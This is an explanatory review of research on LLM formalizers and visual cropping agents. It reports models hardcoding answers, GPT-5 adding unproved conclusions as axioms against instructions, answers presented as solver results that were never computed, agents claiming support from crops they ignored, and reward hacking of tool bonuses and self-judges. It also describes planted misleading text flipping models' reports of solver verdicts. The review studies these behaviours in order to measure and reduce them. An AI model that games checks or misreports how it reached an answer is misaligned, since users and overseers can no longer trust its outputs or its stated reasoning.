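Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often formalizers do the solver's work. They define solver-like behaviour as text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns of the particular problem, which excludes planning the program or restating the constraints.

They illustrate their categories with a small puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Ann has to take chair 1, because Cy can't and Bob must sit to her right. Bob and Cy can take the other two chairs in either order. Suppose the model chooses Ann in 1, Cy in 2 and Bob in 3 in its trace, then writes a Python program.

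| Kind of program | What it does | Output (Ann, Bob, Cy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | `print(1, 3, 2)` | 1, 3, 2 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1, then searches for seats for Bob and Cy | 1, 2, 3 |
| Steered | Searches all six seatings, starting with 1, 3, 2 because the trace found it | 1, 3, 2 |
| Independent | Searches all six seatings in numerical order | 1, 2, 3 |

All four outputs are correct, but the programs behave differently when the trace is wrong. Suppose the model omits the rule about Cy from its trace and arrives at 2, 3, 1, but includes the rule in any program that searches. The hardcoded program prints the wrong seating. The partly fixed program puts Ann in chair 2, can't seat the other two, and reports that the puzzle has no solution. The steered program rejects its first candidate and then finds a correct one. The independent program doesn't try the trace's answer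 first.

### How Amonkar and colleagues tested for it

The study used 100 problems from each of four datasets. Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that suits everyone, and Meeting Planning asks for a route through a city that lets someone meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, and BlocksWorld asks how to rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models formalized each dataset in two languages, one declarative and one imperative. A declarative program specifies what counts as a solution, and a solver does the searching. The researchers used the planning language PDDL for BlocksWorld and the solver Z3 for the other datasets. The imperative language was Python, in which the model has to write the search itself.

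GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs in both languages, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used one language per dataset, for a total of 2,000 generations, each consisting of a trace and a program. The study excludes Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their developers release at most a summary of the trace, so users of those models can't check for solver-like behaviour either.

Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled every paragraph of every trace and classified the programs. To check the paragraph labels, a person labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's answers and agreed on 103 of them, or 94%. A person also agreed with 38 of 40 program labels, but this check was weaker because the person had seen Gemma's evidence first.

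### Solving is common, and using the result is rare

Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens, even though the Python and Z3 prompts told the models to write a program "rather than solving it yourself in prose". In 77% of traces, the solver-like paragraphs alone contained a complete answer.

This work took up an average of 6,123 of the 26,572 tokens in a DeepSeek trace. On Meeting Planning, the solver-like tokens per trace rose from 3,873 for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third. A solver should save the most effort on large searches.

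Yet only 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, used any of the answer from the trace. Of these, 88 were partly fixed, 47 were hardcoded and 28 were steered. The solver was therefore completely replaced in fewer than 3% of programs, and 40 of the 47 hardcoded ones came from a single combination, GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python. Models typically solved the problem twice, once in words and once in code. When an independent program could be compared with a complete answer in the trace, the two answers were identical in 88% of cases.

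The 9% figure depends on Gemma detecting when a program uses material from the trace. A person checked ten programs that Gemma had labeled independent even though the trace contained a full answer, and agreed with all ten labels. Ten checks are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to about a quarter.

The distinction can be fine. In one published example, GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting, and Frank did not want to meet after 9:30. In its trace, GPT-OSS first found the only free slot, 9:00 to 9:30. It was unsure whether Frank's preference applied to the start or the end of the meeting, so it cited that solution and wrote a program requiring the meeting to end by 9:30. Gemma classified the program as independent. Both readings lead to the same slot here, so relying on the solution did no harm, but on another problem it could exclude a valid answer.

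### When the trace is wrong

| Kind of program | Number that ran | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

The zero for hardcoded programs is almost true by definition, since a program that only prints the trace's answer is right exactly when that answer is right. The 32% for independent programs is more informative because it shows that running a real search can correct the model's mistake.

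But it often doesn't. Of the 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace. Gemma may have missed some borrowing, but a simpler explanation is that the model misread the problem once and used that misreading in both the trace and the program, an error no solver can correct.

When the trace's answer was right, every kind of program was correct at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hardcoded programs passed. A test that checks only the output therefore can't distinguish a program that searches from one that prints a remembered answer.

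This matters most when nobody checks the answer independently. In the study, a script tested each output against the problem's constraints and caught the 19 wrong hardcoded programs. Someone without such a script, who trusted the output because a program produced it, would have accepted all 19. A hardcoded program is easy to recognise by reading it, but a partly hardcoded one is harder because an order of visits that the model chose in its trace looks much like a constraint from the problem.

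Solving the problem in the trace seems to make little difference to accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues compared generations for the same problem and found that ten more percentage points of solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point increase in accuracy (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Programs from traces with no solver-like text were 9 points less accurate, mainly because more of them crashed, so working through an example may help a model write code that runs.

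### The effect of the programming language

An earlier study, *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), found that requiring code doesn't guarantee that the code computes the answer. Models told to use code for a number puzzle often wrote programs that resembled reasoning in words, without the efficiency of a real search.

Amonkar and colleagues found that the language matters more than which model writes the program. On Meeting Planning, the solver-like share of the trace was 20 percentage points higher in Python than in Z3. On Calendar Scheduling the difference was 6 points and on ZebraLogic 3. The design of the languages explains the pattern. With Z3, the solver chooses the order in which to visit friends. In Python, the model has to program a search over possible orders, which is harder than working out one order in the trace. Finding a free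 slot in a calendar takes only a simple loop, so Python adds little difficulty there. (BlocksWorld showed a 16-point difference, but its PDDL prompt included a reference version of the problem, so that comparison is less fair.)

Switching to a declarative language as a remedy can introduce other failures. On Meeting Planning, 71 of Qwen's 100 Z3 programs produced no output. Most failures of this kind in the study came from Qwen calling Z3 functions that don't exist.

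### Warnings, batches and hidden values

The researchers tried two warnings. One told the model not to work out the answer and then write code that outputs it, and the other told it not to substitute the given values into calculations. Each reduced the solver-like share of the trace from 20% to roughly 15%, with no change in accuracy.

The warnings worked best against fully hardcoded programs, the most obvious form of this shortcut. On Meeting Planning, GPT-OSS wrote 40 of them without a warning, 0 with the first warning and 1 with the second. But its partly hardcoded programs went from 11 to 15 with the first warning and 7 with the second, so some programs still followed an order of visits chosen in the trace.

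Putting five problems in one prompt cut solver-like tokens per problem by 62%, but total reasoning fell by 61%, so the solver-like share stayed almost unchanged. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 15 to 26 points on ZebraLogic.

Hiding the problem's values from the model worked far better. In a calendar problem, the model might read that Person2 has meetings from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6, and that the new meeting lasts D1 minutes. The numbering is random, so T2 may be earlier or later than T4. The program receives the actual times only when it runs.

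The model can't find a free slot because its input doesn't show whether there is a gap between the two meetings, or whether D1 minutes would fit in it. The input is still enough for the model to write code that sorts the times, finds the gaps and compares them with D1. Graph-count limits a counting module in the same way, by withholding the image vectors.

This reduced solver-like tokens by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the 95% interval (−0.5 to 5.9) includes zero. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, where accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. GPT-OSS solved 28 problems there that it had previously gotten wrong, and for 13 of them its earlier program had inherited from the trace.

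A warning leaves the values in the prompt, so the model may still use them to solve the problem without writing the calculation down. Hiding the values prevents this. It also made Qwen's reasoning 54% longer per problem, apparently because the model considered many awkward cases that the unseen values might contain. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31% shorter.

Amonkar and colleagues tested the effect of hiding values on only two models and on the two datasets whose values separate cleanly from their structure. Renaming the people and colours in a logic-grid puzzle would hide almost nothing, because the puzzle is just as solvable with names like Person1 and Colour2.

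Training is another option. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) trains a model to use prose only for strategy and to do all later reasoning in code. It reports that 99.2% of answers are grounded in code, meaning they appear in a program's output. That measure alone can't rule out hardcoding, since an answer hardcoded as `print(1, 3, 2)` would also count.

### Gaming and ordinary translation errors

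A program can leave all the solving to the solver and still misrepresent the problem. Some misrepresentations are mistakes, but others make the task easier, which suggests the model may be gaming the check. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for such cases in logic problems. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate English premises into axioms for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or refute a conclusion. Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms but can't compare them with the English premises, so a model could add the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

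Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof succeed when a faithful one would not. This definition doesn't require guessing at a model's intentions, but it also counts an accidental mistranslation as gaming if it has the same effect.

Each condition was run three times on 303 problems. In the basic condition, the model wrote the translation and proof together and could answer "Uncertain". In two others, it was given an answer, which could be right or wrong, and had to try to prove it or report failure. One of these two also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

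The models mostly did not force a proof. In the basic condition, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct, and when told to prove a specified answer, they reported failure 40% to 76% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 examined 124 wrong answers and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. Among the other 29, the most common unfaithful addition was unstated common knowledge, in 11 cases. The share of wrong answers with an unfaithful translation was 35% when the prompt included the hint and 16% otherwise. This increase is ambiguous because the hint said that a literal translation may not suffice, so a model that added an unstated fact could have been following the hint.

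The two-stage version produced clearer evidence. The model first translated the problem, then received its own translation with instructions to prove the theorem without changing the axioms. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in one. In 59 of the 105 GPT-5 cases that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. On these problems, runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for runs without them, which is consistent with GPT-5 adding axioms after a proof had failed.

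This looks more deliberate than a mistranslation, since GPT-5 broke an explicit instruction by adding what it had failed to prove. But the second-stage prompt asked for a complete proof even when none existed. In one case, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom and then answered "Uncertain" anyway, so it did not claim to have proved anything. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the other cases ended that way. The separation did not make GPT-5's answers safer on FOLIO, one of the two datasets, where its wrong definite answers rose from 21 in the basic condition to 111 in the two-stage version.

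DeepSeek-R1's errors came earlier and were harder to find. In the same problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs an extra fact connecting Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. This made the premise identical to the conclusion. Claude's check did not catch the error, and the answer, "True", matched the dataset's label.

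DeepSeek-R1 identified the consequence of its choice in its trace, but many human readers would also take "in Tokyo" to mean the Tokyo Olympics. A better test for gaming would check whether translation errors help proofs much more often than they hinder them, since ordinary mistakes should do both. Kim and colleagues couldn't easily make this comparison, because they found most of their cases by looking for proofs that succeeded but gave a wrong answer. Their checks also missed some errors. In a manual review of 50 cases, they found 6 in which Claude had missed an unfaithful translation.

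### Contracts, and a model in place of the solver

Translation is harder when the text relies on unstated assumptions, as contracts do. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on clauses from confidentiality agreements. The models had to decide whether a clause P entails a statement H, contradicts it, or does neither. P entails H if "P and not H" is impossible, and contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible.

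The researchers first relabelled 400 examples by this strict standard, and 71 changed from entailment to neutral. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, so the reference answers are somewhat uncertain.

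Each model translated the clause and statement into logic. The researchers then got one answer by running the Z3 solver on the translation and another by asking the model to classify the translation as if it were running the solver. Models got three chances to repair code that failed.

| Model | Accuracy, model's own classification (%) | Accuracy, Z3 (%) | Code still invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
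| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model was more accurate than Z3, but part of the gap comes from invalid programs, which appear to count as wrong answers. Excluding them would raise Z3's accuracy on DeepSeek's translations from 45% to about 59%. The paper's figures for Claude are inconsistent. The table implies that Z3 had an error rate of 25.5% on Claude's translations, but the paper's breakdown of those errors adds up to 12%. If the 12% figure is correct, Z3 was more accurate than Claude's own classification.

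Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model reports entailment or contradiction as though it had run the Z3 solver, but running Z3 gives "neutral". They report rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, whose rate falls to 28.6% when invalid code is excluded. The user would see a formal translation followed by an answer that doesn't come from it, much like a module network whose count doesn't depend on the marked boxes.

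These rates measure how often the model's answer disagrees with Z3. When they disagree, the model may have answered from the English text and ignored its own formulas, or it may have made a mistake while working through them. Neither requires an intention to mislead, and answering from the text may even give the right answer when the translation has left out an assumption. A program that calls Z3 removes the ambiguity about how the answer was produced.

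A solver can't fix a bad translation, so other researchers check the translation directly. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. However, the check can miss a mistake in the first translation. If DeepSeek-R1's reading of the Tokyo premise were translated back into English as a statement about the Olympics, the second translation into logic would probably agree with the first.

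*FOL-Proof* (2026) avoids this by using fixed rules to derive acceptable translations from the English sentence, then testing whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them. It can certify a translation only if its rules cover the sentence, and it gives no verdict when the check is inconclusive.

### From the solver's verdict to the answer

In many systems, a language model also puts the solver's result into words for the user. Huang and Deng (2026) tested this last step alone in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave five open models small logical formulas, each with a verdict on whether it had a solution. They had checked every verdict independently, so any wrong answer had to come from the wording step.

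Under neutral conditions, only 4 of 240 answers contradicted the verdict, all from Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers planted misleading text in the material the models read, 61% of answers contradicted the verdict. Warning the models about untrusted text reduced this to 14%. In more than half of the contradictory answers, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion, so checking only the repeated verdict would have missed the error.

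The formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, and the study didn't include the leading closed models, so the percentages may not apply to them. The remedy, which doesn't depend on the percentages, is to have ordinary code convert the verdict into the answer, so that no language model can change it. This works whenever the answer follows mechanically from the verdict, as it does for yes-or-no questions, but if the question was mistranslated, the code will still report the answer to the mistranslated version.

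## Visual agents that answer correctly without using what their tools return

A vision-language model that crops an image while reasoning can take the same shortcut as a formalizer, because it receives the whole problem before it calls a tool.

Visual agents are models that alternate between writing and calling a tool. The model receives a photograph and a question, writes some reasoning, and requests a region of the photograph by giving coordinates or writing a few lines of Python. The tool returns an enlarged crop, which the model can use alongside the original photograph in its next step. Cropping should help because large photographs often reach the model at reduced resolution, which blurs small objects. The crop is also supposed to show a user what the answer is based on.

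### How a missed crop earns a reward

Suppose a model is asked whether the slippers on a boat are black, red, blue or pink. It can identify them as blue from the whole photograph. It requests a crop anyway but gives the wrong coordinates, so the crop shows only water. The model writes that the enlarged image confirms the colour, and answers "blue".

Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. DeepEyes, an agent from 2025, receives a bonus whenever it calls a tool and answers correctly. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2. A correct attempt receives 1.2 whether the crop shows slippers or water, and 1.0 if there is no crop. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, which is about 1.13 if there is one attempt of each kind. It therefore reinforces the two attempts with crops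 equally and discourages the direct answer.

On a harder question, the same reward would favour good crops. If the model is right 60% of the time from the whole photograph and 90% of the time with a good crop, the average reward is 0.72 with a useless crop and 1.08 with a good one. The bonus encourages useless tool calls mainly on questions that the model can answer without them.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. It suggested rubber, then requested a crop of the image. The researchers returned random coloured pixels instead, and DeepEyes described the glove's "smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber".

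### CodeV and the content of the crop

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often crops miss their target in *CodeV*. They gave GPT-4o each crop and the question, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted an attempt as faithful if at least one crop passed. On V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, only 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers were faithful by this standard, and only 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner, another cropping agent.

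Their own agent, CodeV, first learned from 333,000 worked examples, then trained by reinforcement with the reward

R = λ_acc · (answer score) + λ_tool · (average score of the tool calls)

The answer has the larger of the two weights. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each crop using only the question and the crop, not the agent's reasoning or code. The score is 1 if the crop clearly shows at least one object in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates, gets a negative score.

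| Agent | V\*: accuracy (%) | V\*: correct and faithful (%) | HR-Bench 8K: accuracy (%) | HR-Bench 8K: correct and faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

The faithful columns are shares of all questions, not just those answered correctly. Among CodeV's correct answers, about 80% came with a relevant crop on V\*, but only 19% did on HR-Bench 8K, which has larger images. Thyme scores low mainly because it rarely calls a tool.

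CodeV makes relevant crops more often than DeepEyes, but the two are equally accurate on V\*. They were also trained on different data. In a fairer comparison using the same starting model, accuracy on V\* was 82.7% when training rewarded only correct answers and 84.8% with the full reward. Hou and colleagues don't report how faithful the answer-only version was, though it drifted towards reasoning in text without tools.

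### FaithEyes and the model as its own judge

*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's verdict during reasoning as well as in the reward. The same model serves as both main agent and judge, under different prompts. The main agent requests crops, and the judge decides whether each one helps with the question and gives a reason. The main agent then receives the verdict, along with the crop if the judge approved it. If the judge rejected the crop, the system discards it, and the main agent can try again or use the original photograph.

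The tool reward is the share of calls that ran successfully and produced something helpful:

r_tool = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

This reward is no higher for two relevant crops than for one, so the agent can't increase it by adding calls. It also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. When Wang, Xing and colleagues made it depend on correctness, up to 18% of calls failed to run at some points in training, and the agent eventually stopped using tools.

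FaithEyes reached 87.4% on V\* and 72.9% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 84.8% and 71.3% for CodeV. The researchers measured faithfulness by having a much larger model check whether each correct answer that came with crops had at least one relevant crop. Discarding bad crops would automatically raise this score, so the figures below include crops that FaithEyes judged unhelpful.

| Version of FaithEyes | Average accuracy on V\* and HR-Bench (%) | Faithful, V\* (%) | Faithful, HR-Bench 4K (%) | Faithful, HR-Bench 8K (%) |
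|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| No verdicts during reasoning | 77.8 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Tool reward not scaled by helpfulness | 78.1 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither | 76.1 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |

This is good evidence that the reward and the verdicts improve the crops. But faithfulness on HR-Bench 8K rose by 48.5 points while average accuracy rose by only 3.3, so many of the new relevant crops probably accompany answers the model would have got right anyway.

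FaithEyes also used fewer tokens per question than CodeV, 4,020 against 5,340 on V\* and 14,269 against 31,088 on HR-Bench 8K. The HR-Bench 8K comparison is less certain because CodeV made 3.1 calls per question in it, whereas Hou and colleagues found that at most 1% of CodeV's attempts used three or more.

### Replacing the crop

A judge can establish that a crop shows the slippers, but not that the agent used the crop to reach its answer. The module-wise scores for `find` had the same limitation. Testing whether an answer depends on what the tool returns requires changing what it returns.

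Hou and colleagues altered the images that tools returned on V\* by masking them, replacing them with noise or unrelated crops, or removing them. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, but its answer changed in only 8% to 10%. DeepEyes' answers changed in about 5% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner's in 1% to 4%. The researchers conclude that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs". That is fair for its reasoning text, but most of its answers evidently didn't need the crop. *FaithEyes* reports no such test, but it does report that more attention goes to text than to images when the model answers, and warns that attention is only a rough indicator of dependence.

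*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that altering the images in the reasoning of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner affected their answers much less than altering the text did.

Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced every crop with a random one from the same photograph and found large differences between agents. In the last column below, agents had to answer once they had used up their 12 calls.

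| Accuracy on V\* (%) | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

The crops made no useful difference for DeepEyes. Thyme's result is weak evidence because Thyme averaged only 0.1 tool calls per question, so there was seldom any tool output to replace.

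The large drops in the bottom three rows overstate how much real crops help, since these improve on Mini-o3's direct answers by only 5.5 points. When given random crops, Mini-o3 often detected that a crop was wrong and kept trying until it ran out of calls, which happened in 85% of attempts. Even when forced to answer, it scored 46 points lower than with no tools, so random crops mislead or distract it.

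An unchanged answer after a bad crop is ambiguous too. The agent may have ignored the crop, or it may have noticed the problem and sensibly gone back to the photograph. A cleaner test would blur the slippers in the whole photograph but return a sharp crop of them, so that only an agent that uses the crop could answer reliably.

### Measuring one crop at a time

Wang, Peng and colleagues also measured how much each crop changes the model's preference for the correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, let g be the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. They calculate g after the real crop and again after a random crop, keeping all the earlier text the same. The difference is the Visual Evidence Gain:

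VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

On V\*, g rose by an average of 0.412 after DeepEyes received a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. The VEG was 0.053, so most of the apparent benefit of cropping didn't depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, g rose by 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a random one, so nearly all of the benefit came from the crop's content. But 64% of its calls came when g was already above 0.95 and had almost no room to rise.

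The researchers then sorted attempts by how well they used tools. The well-calibrated group made up 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts and contributed 7.6 points to its accuracy gain. The total gain was smaller, at 6.9 points, because other groups lost accuracy. This result is partly circular, since an attempt counts as well calibrated only if it has a crop that raises the preference for the correct answer, and gains should therefore concentrate in that group.

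### Relevant crops that the agent misreads

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents correctly describe the crops they receive. They replaced an agent's first crop on V\* with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop that excluded it, then checked whether the agent's next reasoning step described the target as visible. FaithTwI is their own agent.

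| Agent | Target absent, described as visible (%) | Target present, described as not visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 |

DeepEyes's reasoning text describes the target as visible almost regardless of the crop, while CodeV's almost always describes it as missing. CodeV also missed the target in 84.1% of its own crops that showed it. This changes how I'd read the corruption test, because CodeV's reasoning text responds to the crop but is often wrong about it.

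CodeV's habit may come from its worked examples, many of which contain two crops. *FaithEyes*, which adapts the same collection, treats the first crop in such examples as a miss and excludes that call from the training target so that the model won't learn to make a mistake and then correct it. In both of the two-crop attempts that Hou and colleagues print, CodeV begins its response to the first crop the same way, saying it "did not effectively capture" what was needed. If CodeV learned this as a routine, it would reject good crops too, but nobody has tested this explanation.

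Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model during it. The model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the share of irrelevant crops in which it reported seeing the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. Reinforcement learning thus made the model better at answering without tools, while its descriptions of the crops became meaningless.

### Can an agent game the judge?

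The slippers example shows what each reward encourages. The table assumes that a correct answer is worth 1, the tool reward has a weight of 0.2 (as in FaithEyes), and an attempt without a tool call earns no tool reward.

| Correct answer with | Bonus for any call | CodeV's scores | FaithEyes' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crop of the slippers | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A crop of the water | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
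| No crop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CodeV's published scores give a crop that misses its target slightly more reward than no crop. FaithEyes removes that incentive. But both reward an agent for cropping the slippers even when it can already identify their colour without the crop. Neither requires the agent to use the crop, so it can get full reward by cropping the right region and answering from the original photograph.

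A model can also satisfy a judge with a very large crop, since a crop of nearly the whole image contains whatever the question mentions. One of CodeV's published attempts involves a question about where a person is standing relative to a recycling bin, and its second crop covers 73% of the photograph. Hou and colleagues rely on the worked examples and the judge's focus on a crop's main content to discourage this, but their printed scoring prompt sets no limit on crop size. The prompt used to evaluate FaithEyes does rule out near-copies of the whole image.

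A model that judges itself could also become lenient. FaithEyes uses the same weights for both roles, but its training doesn't directly reward lenient verdicts because the verdict text is excluded from the update. The larger outside judge also found most of FaithEyes' crops on V\* relevant. Using that larger model as the judge during training raised faithfulness on V\* only from 86.7% to 88.3%, so it seems unlikely that the model seriously exploited its own judge. But accuracy fell when the researchers raised the tool reward's weight above 0.2, which they attribute to "judge-pleasing calls".

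### Training on questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues avoid rewarding crops at all. They generate questions about small objects whose locations they know, and test the current model on each question with and without the correct crop. A question enters training only if

accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. The test continues throughout training, because a question that once needed a crop may stop needing one as the model improves. About 23% of the questions passed. The reward is for correct answers and proper formatting, plus a bonus for answering without tools on questions where the model can do so reliably.

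The resulting agent, FaithTwI, scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with tools and 71.5% without them. Tools added 5.8 points for FaithTwI and 1.4 for DeepEyes, so FaithTwI's crops contribute more to its accuracy. Without the selection and the bonus, FaithTwI scored 71.9% with tools.

The selection explains much less of FaithTwI's ability to describe crops correctly. FaithTwI identified whether the target was present in 94.5% of the replaced crops, and in 91.9% without the selection and the bonus. When the researchers instead removed an earlier stage of training on 1,000 worked examples, the figure fell to 51.9%. Those examples state whether each crop shows the target, so they supervise the reasoning directly, although the abstract presents the method as not needing such supervision.
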